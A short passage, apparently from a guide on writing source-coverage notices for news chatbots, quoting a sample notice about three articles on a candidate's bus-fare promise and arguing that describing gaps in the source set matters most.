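> This chatbot answers from three news articles published between 2 and 8 May. They cover Reyes's promise on bus fares, its estimated cost and one poll, but not Holm's policies or the election result. We last checked on 10 May. You can tell us if an article is missing.

For a large archive, the notice could give the outlets, the period, the types of article and the number of articles that mention each candidate. The most useful part of the notice is its description of the gaps, because a reader can't infer them from a good answer. Software can count the articles about Holm, but only a person who knows the campaign can tell that the set lacks a cost estimate.
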